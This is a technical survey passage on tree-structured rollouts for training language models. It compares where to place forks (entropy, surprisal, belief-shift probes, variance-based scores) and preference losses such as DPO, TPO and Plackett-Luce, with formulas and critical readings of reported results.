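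Forking at fixed intervals, as in TreePO and TreeRPO, can cut an expression in half. Forking at delimiters such as line breaks avoids this, but a line break is a formatting convention and may not mark a decision.

Entropy and surprisal are easy to confuse, but they can rank positions differently. Suppose that at one position the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and at a second position it gives four tokens equal probability. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.33 at the first position and 1.39 at the second. The surprisal at the first position is 2.30 if the sampler draws the unlikely token and 0.11 if it draws the likely one, while at the second it is always 1.39. An entropy selector therefore always ranks the second position higher, but a surprisal selector ranks the first higher whenever the sampler drew the unlikely token there. According to *Fork Where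 the Model Changes Its Mind*, TreeRL's "entropy" is surprisal. Because surprisal depends on the sampled token, it can also bias the comparison between the original branch and its new siblings.

ARPO, a method for training agents, forks where next-token entropy rises after a tool call. This is a natural place to fork because a search result or an error message can leave the agent with several reasonable next steps. But next-token entropy mixes uncertainty about what to do with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

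### How well uncertainty works

Forking at uncertain positions makes sense because, when one token has nearly all the probability, new continuations will almost always begin with that token and the fork achieves little. Measuring uncertainty also takes little extra computation, since the engine has already computed the token probabilities. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* cites a sampling test from the TreeRL work in which forking by surprisal scored 2.1 points higher on PassRate than random forking. The trees had the same shape, and the surprisal version generated about 8 per cent fewer tokens. This is decent evidence that forking by surprisal helps produce correct answers, but weaker evidence about credit assignment.

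Li and colleagues' method, DART, combines entropy with other conditions. It excludes candidate clause ends in the last 20 per cent of each chain, where the model is mostly finalising its answer, and shortlists the six with the highest entropy from the rest. It then randomly draws a shortlisted position and one of its coding hints as a pair, favouring pairs where the model would be likely to write the hint itself. The fork therefore lands where the model is uncertain and a switch to code fits the text.

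TreePO, by contrast, provides evidence against using the model's probabilities to divide a branching budget. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* reports that when TreePO's developers used these probabilities to allocate branches among its fixed segments, the results were worse than with a uniform allocation. This is only indirect evidence about where to place a fork, because TreePO's possible fork positions stayed on the same grid.

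Token entropy is also a problem when a chain has several forks, because uncertain tokens tend to occur close together and the forks cluster in one passage. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* measured how often two forks in a chain were within 5 per cent of the chain's length of each other. This happened for 23.6 per cent of pairs when forks were chosen by token entropy and 8.9 per cent when they were chosen at random. Averaging entropy over each sentence and forking at the start of the most uncertain sentences reduced the figure to 12.9 per cent.

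The same work compared five selectors, first for sampling and then inside its full training method, DATPO. The attention selector takes the 20% of steps that most influence later tokens and forks at the earliest of them. Sibling diversity is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of sibling texts (numerical representations of their meaning). The last two columns give accuracy on MATH500, a test set of 500 mathematics problems, after training on the MATH dataset.

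| Selector | PassRate, % | Sibling diversity | MATH500, one attempt, % | MATH500, eight attempts, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0 | 0.080 | 61.5 | 81.6 |
| Fixed grid | 13.3 | 0.085 | 61.1 | 80.6 |
| Attention | 14.7 | 0.087 | 62.1 | 80.7 |
| Token entropy | 12.0 | 0.107 | 61.3 | 80.3 |
| Sentence entropy | 17.3 | 0.105 | 63.5 | 81.7 |

Forking by sentence entropy gave the best training results. It beat attention by 1.4 points with one attempt, but beat random forking by only 0.1 points with eight. Random forking slightly beat token entropy on both training measures. The table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated training runs, so most of these gaps could be noise.

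Choosing fork points by token entropy produced the most diverse siblings but a lower PassRate than using a fixed grid. Diverse text is therefore a poor substitute for diverse outcomes, since two siblings can have very different text and still receive the same reward.

DATPO also decides which prompts deserve forks. It first samples a few complete chains and computes the share that are correct, $V(\text{root})$. The number of forks per chain is then

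$$\hat K=\lceil K_{\max}(1-V(\text{root}))\rceil$$

where $K_{\max}$ is the maximum and the brackets mean rounding up. A similar formula sets the number of continuations per fork. A prompt whose first chains are all correct gets no forks, which is sensible because its outcome is probably settled. A prompt whose first chains all fail gets the most. That helps if the aim is to find a first correct answer, but for credit assignment a hopeless problem is as uninformative as an easy one.

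### Choices that affect the reward

*EPIG-Tree* argues that entropy is the wrong target because it shows whether branches can differ but not whether the difference matters. The tree is used to estimate the policy gradient, the direction in which training should change the model's parameters, so forks are most useful where they most reduce the error in that estimate per unit of compute.

Let $h$ be a prefix, $a$ the next action and $Y$ the final reward. Let $\mu_h$ be the weight of the prefix in training, for example how often the model reaches it, and let $\psi_h(a)$ be the gradient of the action's log probability. One sample contributes $Z_h=\mu_h\psi_h(a)Y$ to the gradient. The variance of this contribution splits into two terms:

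$$\text{Var}(Z_h)=\mu_h^2\,\text{Var}_a[\psi_h(a)Q_h(a)]+\mu_h^2\,\mathbb{E}_a[\psi_h(a)\psi_h(a)^\top\sigma_h^2(a)]$$

Here $Q_h(a)$ is the average reward after action $a$, and $\sigma_h^2(a)$ is the variance of the reward after that action. Entropy does not appear in either term. The term with $Q_h$ comes from the choice of action, so trying more actions at the prefix reduces the error it causes. Sampling more continuations of the same action reduces the error from the $\sigma_h^2$ term, which comes from randomness after the choice.

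The resulting score for another branch at $h$ is, apart from a small constant in the denominator,

$$S(h)=\frac{\mu_h^2\,\text{tr}\,\text{Var}_a[\psi_h(a)Q_h(a)]}{c_h(m_h+1)^2}$$

where $\text{tr}$ adds up the variances of the gradient's components, $c_h$ is the expected compute for a branch and $m_h$ is the number of actions already tried there. The score falls as the tree tries more actions at the same place. Estimating it requires some trial branches, so *EPIG-Tree* uses entropy or step boundaries to propose positions and the score to choose among them.

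Suppose a model chooses at one position between two equally likely phrasings, each of which leads to a correct answer half the time. At another position, it chooses between two approaches: one has probability 0.9 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the other has probability 0.1 and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The choice of phrasing has about twice the entropy (0.69 against 0.33), but only the choice of approach affects the average reward.

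The published formula needs a correction to rank these positions properly. It multiplies the gradient by the raw value $Q_h(a)$, so the result doesn't go to zero when every action is equally good. If we take the gradient with respect to the two logits and hold everything else equal, the variance is 0.125 for the phrasings and 0.012 for the approaches, which is the wrong order. An implementation should therefore subtract the prefix's average value from $Q_h(a)$ before scoring a position, which changes the variances to 0 and 0.041.

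The best evidence for the argument comes from tasks with clear states and actions. *EPIG-Tree* tested selectors on Wordle, a word-guessing game, using a fixed model and comparing estimated values with reference values from many continuations. The mean squared error was 0.523 for its own score, 0.568 for entropy and 1.094 for uniform placement. A simpler score that used only the variance of the values did worst, at 1.389. On this task, entropy did much better than uniform placement and nearly as well as the more elaborate method.

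In Wordle training with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the final win rate was 85.0 per cent with the *EPIG-Tree* score, 82.5 with entropy, 80.5 with uniform forks and 79.0 with ordinary GRPO. Each method was run with only two random seeds, so the 2.5-point lead over entropy is tentative. On single-turn mathematics, the differences between selectors were within the noise of a single seed. Fixing a bug that applied branch advantages to the wrong tokens had a much larger effect, raising accuracy on a hard set of school-level problems from 54.7 to 78.1 per cent with the *EPIG-Tree* score and from 62.5 to 78.1 per cent with uniform forks.

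### Progress towards a reference answer

Search agents offer another way to judge a position before the final reward arrives. If a retrieved document helps, the correct answer should become more probable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, measure this with the reference answer $a=(a_1,\dots,a_L)$, which has $L$ tokens:

$$s(h)=\exp\Big(\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid h,a_{<j})\Big)$$

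The quantity $s(h)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens after the search history $h$. The information gain of a turn is the increase in $s$ since the previous turn. A node's score, $\text{val}(h)$, is the average of $s(h)$ and the latest gain. The sampler chooses nodes to expand with probability proportional to $\exp(\gamma\,\text{val}(h))$, where the constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the sampler favours high scores.

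For example, suppose one search raises $s$ from 0.2 to 0.6 and another leaves it at 0.2. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.1. The sampler picks the higher-scoring node 60 per cent of the time with $\gamma=1$ and 88 per cent with $\gamma=5$.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained with $\gamma=1$ averaged 39.9 per cent over seven question-answering datasets. With $\gamma=0$, which makes the choice uniform, it averaged 35.5 per cent, and $\gamma=5$ did worse than $\gamma=1$ on most datasets. Zhang and colleagues also tried random trees that used information gain only to assign credit, which averaged 35.8 per cent. This suggests that most of the benefit came from choosing what to expand. Training took 443 seconds per step, compared with 369 for a method that sampled separate chains and used information gain as a reward.

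This selector favours promising nodes, including those where the correct answer already has a probability near 1 and further siblings will nearly all succeed. Favouring such nodes makes most sense on hard questions, where even the most promising node is far from certain to succeed. The method also needs a reference answer whose probability it can measure, so it doesn't suit tasks with many valid responses. Expanding promising paths more often also biases its samples away from the model's own distribution.

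### Asking for the answer early

Belief-shift branching, which *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* introduced in September 2026, needs no reference answer to place a fork. It tracks the answer that the model would give if it had to stop reasoning, and forks where this changes most. The version called PROBE-JS works as follows:

1. Generate a complete chain and list its line breaks. Keep at most 16, evenly spaced.
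2. At each line break, take the text so far and append a short phrase such as "So the final answer is".
3. Record the 20 most probable next tokens and their probabilities. This distribution is the model's current "belief" about the answer. The probe doesn't become part of the chain.
4. Compare the distributions at consecutive line breaks using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
5. Find the largest change and fork at the line break before it, so that the new siblings rewrite the step that caused the change.

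For two distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m=(p+q)/2$, the divergence is

$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}+\frac12\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}$$

The sums run over the possible next tokens $v$. The divergence is zero when the distributions match and at most $\log 2$, about 0.69. This upper limit matters because the engine returns only 20 tokens, and with the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence, a single token that drops off the list could produce a very large score. PROBE-JS gives a missing token half the smallest probability on that list and rescales the distribution to add up to 1.

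Suppose the model gives answer 3 a probability of 0.7 and answer 7 a probability of 0.3. If the next step changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.13. If it changes them only to 0.65 and 0.35, the divergence is 0.0014. The method would fork before the step that caused the larger change, without using any information about which answer is correct.

The score limits how much the probability that the probe assigns to the first token of the correct answer can change, to at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{JS}}$. In the example, the limits are 0.51 and 0.05, and the actual changes are 0.5 and 0.05. A tiny score therefore rules out a large change in this probability, but a large score doesn't guarantee progress or damage, because the model may have switched from one wrong answer to another. The limit doesn't apply to $V^*$ itself, because the answer the model gives when forced to stop can differ from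 the one it would reach with more reasoning.

Two other versions use the model's internal state. LENS-SHIFT measures how much probability each layer assigns to the chain's final answer, then looks for large changes in this profile between line breaks. The other learns a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to gaining or losing confidence. Training the model would make this direction out of date, so it was used only in the offline test.

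### The offline test against value curves

Before training, *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* tested how well each selector found the turns in the value curve, using four models, 60 AIME problems and the 198 problems of GPQA-Diamond. For each problem, a model wrote one chain. The paper cut each chain at up to 128 line breaks and estimated $V^*$ at each break from sixteen completions. It excluded chains whose value never changed.

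Each selector chose ten breaks. The test drew straight lines between the values at those breaks and added up the absolute differences from the full curve. A selector that finds the turning points gives a small error. These are the averages over the four models:

| Selector | Error on AIME | Error on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.168 | 6.133 |
| Evenly spaced | 4.156 | 6.124 |
| Entropy | 4.100 | 6.041 |
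| Blind line-break placement | 4.089 | 6.056 |
| GPT-5.5 rating each step | 4.069 | 6.042 |
| PROBE-JS | 4.071 | 5.988 |
| LENS-SHIFT | 4.061 | 5.938 |
| Learned direction | 3.999 | 5.935 |
| Best possible ten breaks | 2.874 | 4.499 |

Using entropy to place forks did no better overall than placing them blindly at line breaks. It was slightly worse on AIME and slightly better on GPQA-Diamond. Some version of belief shift scored highest for every combination of model and benchmark, although testing several versions gave the approach more chances to score highest.

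The advantage is also small compared with what is theoretically possible. PROBE-JS closed about 7 per cent of the gap between random placement and the best ten breaks on AIME, and 9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. Entropy closed 5 and 6 per cent respectively. Part of the remaining gap cannot be closed, because the best ten breaks fit the noise in the estimated curve as well as its real turns.

Noise also affects the most striking example, a single AIME chain with ten forks per selector. The value changes next to the PROBE-JS forks added up to 1.56, compared with 0.44 for entropy, which placed six forks where every completion was already correct. But each value is a rough estimate from 16 completions. Even if the true value stayed at 0.8 throughout, ten comparisons would show changes totalling about 1.1 on average. Estimates barely vary in a settled region, so forks there add almost nothing to the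 total. The example therefore shows clearly that PROBE-JS avoided settled text, but is much weaker evidence that it found the exact turning points.

### Training with belief-shift forks

The training experiments compared four selectors using the same tree shape, data, reward and optimiser. One forked at the midpoint, and another, labelled "entropy", actually used average surprisal over each segment. The figures are percentages averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, or over the easy, medium and hard parts of a programming benchmark.

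| Model and task | Midpoint | Surprisal | PROBE-JS | LENS-SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 19.5 | 20.7 | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B, code | 31.0 | 29.0 | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| Nemotron-9B, mathematics | 40.9 | 40.0 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Nemotron-9B, code | 64.5 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 28.6 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 31.8 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 31.4 |

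OLMo-3-7B gained 2.6 points in mathematics and 3.9 points in code over the best baseline. Nemotron-9B gained 4.2 points in mathematics, but about two-thirds of that came from AIME 2026, which has only 30 problems and counts as much in the average as the two much larger benchmarks. Midpoint forking scored highest on Nemotron-9B code, and all the differences on Qwen3-4B were about a point or less. Surprisal scored lower than the midpoint in four of the six rows. Its low compute use is a weak argument for it because the midpoint takes even less.

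Each figure comes from the run's best checkpoint, chosen by its average score on the same benchmarks. Because validation runs every 20 steps, this choice favours lucky scores and inflates all the results. When the comparison uses a fixed training budget instead, both belief-shift versions fall to 21.2 on OLMo-3-7B mathematics. A belief-shift method still leads in mathematics on all three models, so checkpoint selection doesn't explain that lead, but the surprisal selector leads on Qwen3-4B code. The results don't include the spread over repeated training runs, so small differences are hard to interpret.

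The Qwen gains may be small because training made the model's siblings too similar. In a separate test on six problems, new siblings from a trained Qwen model reached the same answer as the original chain 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent before training and 0 per cent for the OLMo model before its reinforcement learning. When most siblings repeat the original answer, even a well-placed fork produces few different answers to compare. PROBE-JS still ranked the positions usefully, as siblings disagreed with the original answer 55 per cent of the time in the top third of positions by score and 24 per cent in the bottom third.

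This was a small test, with 102 siblings from the trained Qwen model, which came from an earlier run. Agreement on answers is also only a rough measure of training signal, because siblings with different wrong answers receive the same correctness reward, just as siblings with the same answer do. The OLMo model's 0 per cent agreement therefore doesn't mean that its forks always produced different rewards.

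The details of the probe and the training update mattered at least as much as the choice between selectors. For mathematics, PROBE-JS used only the first token of the answer, which may not distinguish two numbers that begin with the same digit. Using four tokens raised the OLMo-3-7B average from 23.3 to 26.8. Replacing the training update with standard GRPO, with the same forks, lowered the average to 15.2.

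### Picking a selector for a new task

The midpoint is a good default when each chain has one fork, and even spacing is a good default when it has several. A more complicated selector should have to beat these on the task itself. Some choices are fairly safe:

1. Fork only at complete steps, such as line breaks, sentence ends or agent turns. Leave out the end of the chain, where the answer is usually settled. For base models, *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* searched only the first half, because on repetitive early outputs the largest shift tended to fall on the last few tokens.
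2. If the chain has several forks and uses entropy, average it over sentences or set a minimum distance between forks.
3. If the task has a short final answer, try an answer probe. It should cover enough tokens to distinguish likely answers. It added at most about 1.3 per cent to the computation of a training step in mathematics and 4.3 per cent in code.
4. If an agent's task has a reference answer, try information gain. If it doesn't, and the environment can restore saved states, trial continuations and the *EPIG-Tree* score are an option.

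Running probes alongside normal generation can cause problems in the inference engine. On Nemotron-9B, it made responses become much shorter within about 60 training steps. Moving the probes to a separate copy of the model avoided this.

### A cheaper test to run before training

A full value curve takes too many completions for routine use. It is enough to test the positions that the selectors actually choose:

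1. Take about 100 training prompts that the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes doesn't. Generate one chain for each.
2. Run every selector on the same chains, including random and midpoint forking as controls.
3. Sample eight continuations from each chosen fork and eight more from the end of the step that follows it in the original chain.
4. Let $\hat V_1$ and $\hat V_2$ be the shares of correct answers before and after that step, and let $n$ be the number of continuations in each set. Calculate the following quantity and average it over the chains:

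$$(\hat V_2-\hat V_1)^2-\frac{\hat V_1(1-\hat V_1)+\hat V_2(1-\hat V_2)}{n-1}$$

On average, the subtraction removes the change that sampling noise alone would produce. Individual results can be negative, but a higher average means the selector finds steps that affect the outcome more.

5. Count how often pairs of continuations from the same fork receive different rewards. This check matters most for surprisal and belief shift, which choose a position partly because of what the original chain did there. The new siblings may not do anything so unusual.
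6. Compare the selectors prompt by prompt, and resample the prompts to get a confidence interval for each difference.

With five selectors, this takes at most 8,000 continuations, about as many outputs as 21 training steps in the belief-shift experiments. Repeating the test on a checkpoint from partway through training would show whether siblings have started to agree almost everywhere. If they have, changing the selector will probably help less than choosing harder prompts.

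## Ranking many stored branches with a preference loss

The simplest way to train on a stored tree is to turn its branches into preference pairs and apply DPO. What the model can learn from a pair depends on where the two outputs split.

### What happens to the shared prefix

In the example tree, the log probability of A cancelled when DPO compared a1 with a2. The same happens with any shared prefix $p$. If the preferred output continues it with $u_w$ and the rejected one with $u_l$, only the difference between the log ratios of the two continuations remains. This difference is $\Delta=h_\theta((x,p),u_w)-h_\theta((x,p),u_l)$, and the gradient of the loss is

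$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u_w\mid x,p)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u_l\mid x,p)\big]$$

No term in this gradient directly raises or lowers the probability of the prefix $p$. The model still conditions on $p$ when it predicts the continuations. Because it uses the same parameters to predict the prefix, an update can change the prefix's probability as a side effect.

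In the example tree, only a1 was correct. At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, the factor in front of the bracket is 0.05. Each pair therefore pushes the log probability of every token in these pieces of text by the following amounts:

| Training pairs | A | a1 | a2 | B | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 over a2 | 0 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 over b1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
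| a1 over b2 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| All three pairs | +0.10 | +0.15 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| A over B, and a1 over a2 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the sibling pair, the pairs that cross from one subtree to the other train the first step. But they also lower the probabilities of b1 and b2, which tied with each other. The last row avoids this by comparing A and B on their own, as short texts.

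The cancellation only works if the implementation sums token log probabilities. Some variants of DPO divide by the length of the output, which leaves a gradient on the prefix proportional to $1/|y_w|-1/|y_l|$. If the preferred output is shorter, the loss pushes up the probability of the shared prefix even though both outputs contain it. Treating the prefix as part of the prompt removes the problem.

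### Pairs at every step

In *Chain of Preference Optimization*, Zhang and colleagues regard the cancellation as a defect of training on whole outputs. In their example, one path reads "5 + 4 = 9 and 9 + 2 = 11" and the other is identical except that it ends in 15. Only the last number gets any gradient. Their remedy is to build pairs at each step of the search:

1. From each partial solution, sample 10 candidate next steps.
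2. Ask the same model whether each candidate is "likely" or "impossible" to lead to the answer. Convert the verdicts to scores of 10 and 1, and average over repeated verdicts.
3. Keep the five best candidates and continue until the search reaches final answers.
4. At each step on a selected path, prefer that step and reject every sibling that is not on a selected path.

The text before each step is the prompt, so a step that is only shared context in one pair is the preferred continuation in an earlier pair.

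Preference training scored an average of 40.9 per cent over seven datasets with LLaMA2-7B, compared with 38.3 for supervised training on the selected paths alone. The figures were 45.2 and 43.1 for LLaMA2-13B, and 49.1 and 45.8 for Mistral-7B. The rejected steps therefore seem to contain useful information. The trained models also came close to or beat the results of running a full tree search at answering time, which took about 57 times as long.

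The evidence that cancellation was the problem is weaker. With pairs of whole paths, accuracy on Bamboogle, a question-answering set, fell by 4.6 per cent in relative terms, which is about two correct answers out of 125 questions. The shared prefix made up 28 per cent of the text, so most of each output still had a gradient. Training on pairs of whole paths also penalises correct steps that come after a mistake, which could explain the drop just as well.

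The labels can also be unreliable. A step counts as preferred because it lies on a selected path, even if a rejected sibling scored higher, and a good alternative can be rejected. Zhang and colleagues tried rejecting only the lowest-scoring sibling, or only siblings that scored below the preferred step, and found little difference. When a tree's leaves can be checked, node values give a more direct label, but DPO gives a pair full weight whether the values differ by 0.1 or by 1. When nodes have few leaves, it makes sense to drop pairs whose values differ only slightly.

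The number of possible pairs also grows quickly. Ten siblings make 45 pairs, and many of these compare the same idea in two formats. *MASPRM* (2025), which trains a reward model for teams of agents, keeps at most eight pairs per tree for this reason. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) aims to shorten reasoning, so it needs only one pair per saved position, with the shortest continuation that passes verification as the preferred response and the original continuation as the rejected one. It also caps the number of pairs per question so that long outputs with many fork points don't dominate the data.

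### Building a tree from old agent runs

A stored tree can be built from separate runs, without a tree sampler. *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) merged runs of a web agent wherever they reached the same page. It treats two states as the same if their cleaned-up web addresses match and either the page images are identical or the agent took equivalent actions since the address changed. Before merging, 39 per cent of the labels in one dataset and 27 per cent in the other conflicted, with the same action in the same state marked correct in one run and incorrect in another.

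At each merged state, Chen and colleagues rank the actions by a reward that combines progress towards the goal, repeated states, whether the action worked and whether its format was valid. They then train on pairs of actions with a weighted DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{|r_w-r_l|}{\text{std}(R_s)}\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the two actions, and $\text{std}(R_s)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards of all actions at state $s$. The weight is intended to concentrate training on the states where the choice matters most, but it can't do that at states with only two actions. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5, and rewards of 0 and 0.01 have a standard deviation of 0.005, so the weight is 2 in both cases. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between important and unimportant states. Weighting by the reward gap $r_w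 - r_l$ alone would favour the important ones.

The results are still encouraging. On 300 tasks from real websites, a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 38.4 per cent with this loss and 34.0 per cent with DPO. The DPO baseline already used labels from the tree, so this gap doesn't measure the value of merging. A better test of merging comes from KTO, which learns from single outputs marked good or bad. With KTO, the success rate rose from 27.1 to 34.4 per cent when training used tree labels instead of whole-run labels. With 300 tasks, that gain is about twice its standard error.

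Unlike sampled trees, merged trees can contain "siblings" that started from different states. For example, two visits to pages that look identical can differ in what is already in the shopping basket.

### One ranked list per problem

TPO gives up pairs and trains on all the stored outputs for a problem together. Liao and colleagues give each output $y_i$ a score $v_i$ between 0 and 1, with higher scores for better outputs, and use DPO's implicit reward $r_i=\beta h_\theta(x,y_i)$ as the model's own ranking score. The loss for one problem is a weighted sum over all pairs with different scores:

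$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}}=-\sum_{v_i>v_j}\lambda_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

$$\lambda_{ij}=\big|2^{v_i}-2^{v_j}\big|\cdot\Big|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau(i))}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau(j))}\Big|$$

The rank $\tau(i)$ is the position of $y_i$ when the outputs are sorted by $r_i$, so it changes as the model learns. With two outputs and no weight, the loss is ordinary DPO.

The weight comes from web search, where it measures how much a standard quality score for a page of results would change if two results swapped places. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, had already applied it to language models. For an output with score 1 at rank 1 and an output with score 0 at rank 4, the first factor is $2-1=1$. With base-2 logarithms the second is $1-0.43=0.57$, so the weight is 0.57. Other cases show how steeply the weight falls:

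| Scores | Ranks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 4 | 0.57 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 2 | 0.37 |
| 1 and 0 | 9 and 10 | 0.012 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 4 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 1 and 4 | 0.24 |

Liao and colleagues give no base for the logarithm. Natural logarithms would make every weight 1.44 times as large as base-2 logarithms would, which matters little with an optimiser such as AdamW that rescales its gradients.

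Before the first update, the model is identical to its reference copy, so every $r_i$ is zero and all the outputs tie. The ranks then depend on how the sorting routine breaks the tie. In a list of ten, the same pair could start with a weight of 0.71 or 0.012, depending on the order of the outputs in the file. Shuffling each list keeps that order from systematically biasing the weights.

Because the loss compares whole outputs, the cancellation still applies to each pair in the list. A step therefore gets a gradient only from pairs where the other output had left the path before that step. If most branches fork late, the early steps get very little training. The loss doesn't use node values or any other summary of the tree, and would work the same way on ten separate outputs.

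The formula doesn't support Liao and colleagues' further suggestion that the weights counteract a known weakness of DPO, which can make the preferred output less probable as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Adding the same amount to every $r_i$ changes neither the differences nor the ranks, so the loss can stay the same while all the outputs become more or less probable. Anyone using such a loss should log the probability of the preferred outputs during training.

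### The Plackett–Luce alternative

The best-known loss for a full ranking comes from the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best output from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. With the outputs numbered from best to worst, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\log\frac{\exp(r_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{N}\exp(r_j)}$$

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a list of $N$ outputs supplies $N-1$ such choices and so carries more information than any single pair from it. However, the loss uses only the order of the outputs, so it treats scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, an example given by Liu and colleagues.

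Ties are a bigger problem for trees with right-or-wrong rewards. The example tree has one success and three failures, and Plackett–Luce needs an order for the failures. If a program picks one at random, the initial pushes on the four outputs, leaving out $\beta$, are +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. This pushes one failed output up and another down, although both have the same reward. The TPO sum skips tied pairs.

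In Liao and colleagues' comparison using Qwen2-7B, Plackett–Luce averaged 51.62 per cent, below both a plain pairwise loss (53.27) and the weighted loss (54.43). Liu and colleagues similarly found that Plackett–Luce was no better than DPO trained on all pairs for summaries and dialogues. Their weighted loss beat DPO by 1.2 points on summaries and 3.1 on dialogues when a language model judged the outputs. There is little reason to choose Plackett–Luce for a tree unless the ranking is complete and reliable.

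### The adaptive step reward

Outputs from a tree often share much of their text, which makes the difference $r_i-r_j$ smaller. TPO's second component is meant to compensate. It lines up the two outputs step by step and multiplies each step's contribution by 1 plus the cosine similarity of the two steps' embeddings:

$$r_i-r_j\;\rightarrow\;\sum_k\big(1+\cos(e_k^i,e_k^j)\big)\big(r_k^i-r_k^j\big)$$

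Here $e_k^i$ is the embedding of step $k$ in output $i$, and $r_k^i$ is the part of the implicit reward that comes from that step.

This can't restore any margin on shared text. An identical step has similarity 1 and gets the largest factor, 2, but the factor multiplies a difference of zero, so the product is zero, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. The mechanism raises the weight of steps that differ but have similar meanings. If two versions of step 2 have similarity 0.9 and two versions of step 3 have similarity 0.2, step 2 gets a factor of 1.9 and step 3 gets 1.2.

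One argument for this is that two nearly identical steps with different outcomes may contain the decisive mistake. But they may also be two phrasings of the same correct step, with the mistake in a later step. The steps are also easy to misalign. If one output splits a calculation over two steps, every later comparison is off by one.

Most of the effect may come from what amounts to a larger $\beta$. If all the steps had the same similarity $c$, the mechanism would be identical to multiplying $\beta$ by $1+c$, and steps in solutions to the same problem tend to have fairly similar embeddings.

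Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B 20 times with the mechanism and 20 times without it. The mechanism improved accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount on each of four benchmarks, between 0.2 and 0.65 points. Both sets of runs used the same settings, so they don't rule out the explanation based on $\beta$.

### How much of TPO's gain comes from ranking

The training data started from 10,795 mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. Liao and colleagues had Qwen2-7B-Instruct continue the correct solution from intermediate steps until every problem had 10 solutions. ChatGPT then gave each one a score from −100 to 100, with the correct solution as a guide. These scores need rescaling before they go into the weight, since $2^{95}$ would swamp everything else. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

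| Model | Before | Supervised | DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.81 | 27.44 | 27.98 | 32.22 |
| Qwen2-7B | 45.23 | 50.00 | 50.89 | 54.43 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 69.48 | 70.26 | 71.92 | 73.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.79 | 55.95 | 56.40 | 60.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.81 | 41.67 | 49.22 | 51.82 |

TPO beat DPO on all five models, but it also learned from ten solutions per problem instead of two, and from graded scores instead of a simple preference. When Liao and colleagues removed the list ranking, Qwen2-7B lost 2.44 points, compared with 0.43 when they removed the step reward. The 2.44-point loss is hard to interpret because going back to pairs also removes most of the solutions.

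An appendix to the TPO paper has a fairer comparison, in which DPO uses more pairs from the same lists:

| Training | Qwen2-7B | DeepSeekMath-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, original set-up | 50.89 | 71.92 |
| DPO, each solution against the next in rank | 51.63 | 72.11 |
| DPO, best solution against each of the others | 53.27 | 72.68 |
| TPO without the step reward | 54.00 | 73.11 |
| TPO | 54.43 | 73.36 |

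For Qwen2-7B, DPO that pairs the best solution with each of the others gains 2.38 points over the original set-up, two-thirds of TPO's total advantage of 3.54 points. The list loss adds 0.73 and the step reward 0.43. For DeepSeekMath-7B, the extra pairs account for just over half of the advantage. The spread of the 20 repeated runs suggests that chance variation in these averages is only about 0.2 points, so the remaining advantage is probably real, though much smaller than in the headline comparison.

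The choice of pairs mattered as well as their number. Comparing neighbours in the ranking gives nine pairs per problem, the same number as comparing every other branch with the best one, but it recovered only 0.74 points for Qwen2-7B. Neighbours often differ little in quality, and their order depends on fine distinctions made by ChatGPT.

With Qwen2-7B, the plain pairwise loss has the same scores on all four benchmarks as DPO with the best solution against the rest, which suggests that both table rows report the same run. If so, the experiments never tested an unweighted loss over all 45 pairs, and the effect of the weights is unknown.

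Qwen2-7B's benchmark scores also look odd. Before training, the model solved 54 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 34 per cent of those in SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. Mistral-7B solved 14 per cent of MATH and 54 per cent of SVAMP. The grading program probably failed to recognise some of Qwen's correct answers. If so, part of the training gain came from learning an acceptable format. On MATH, TPO beat DPO by 1.2 points.

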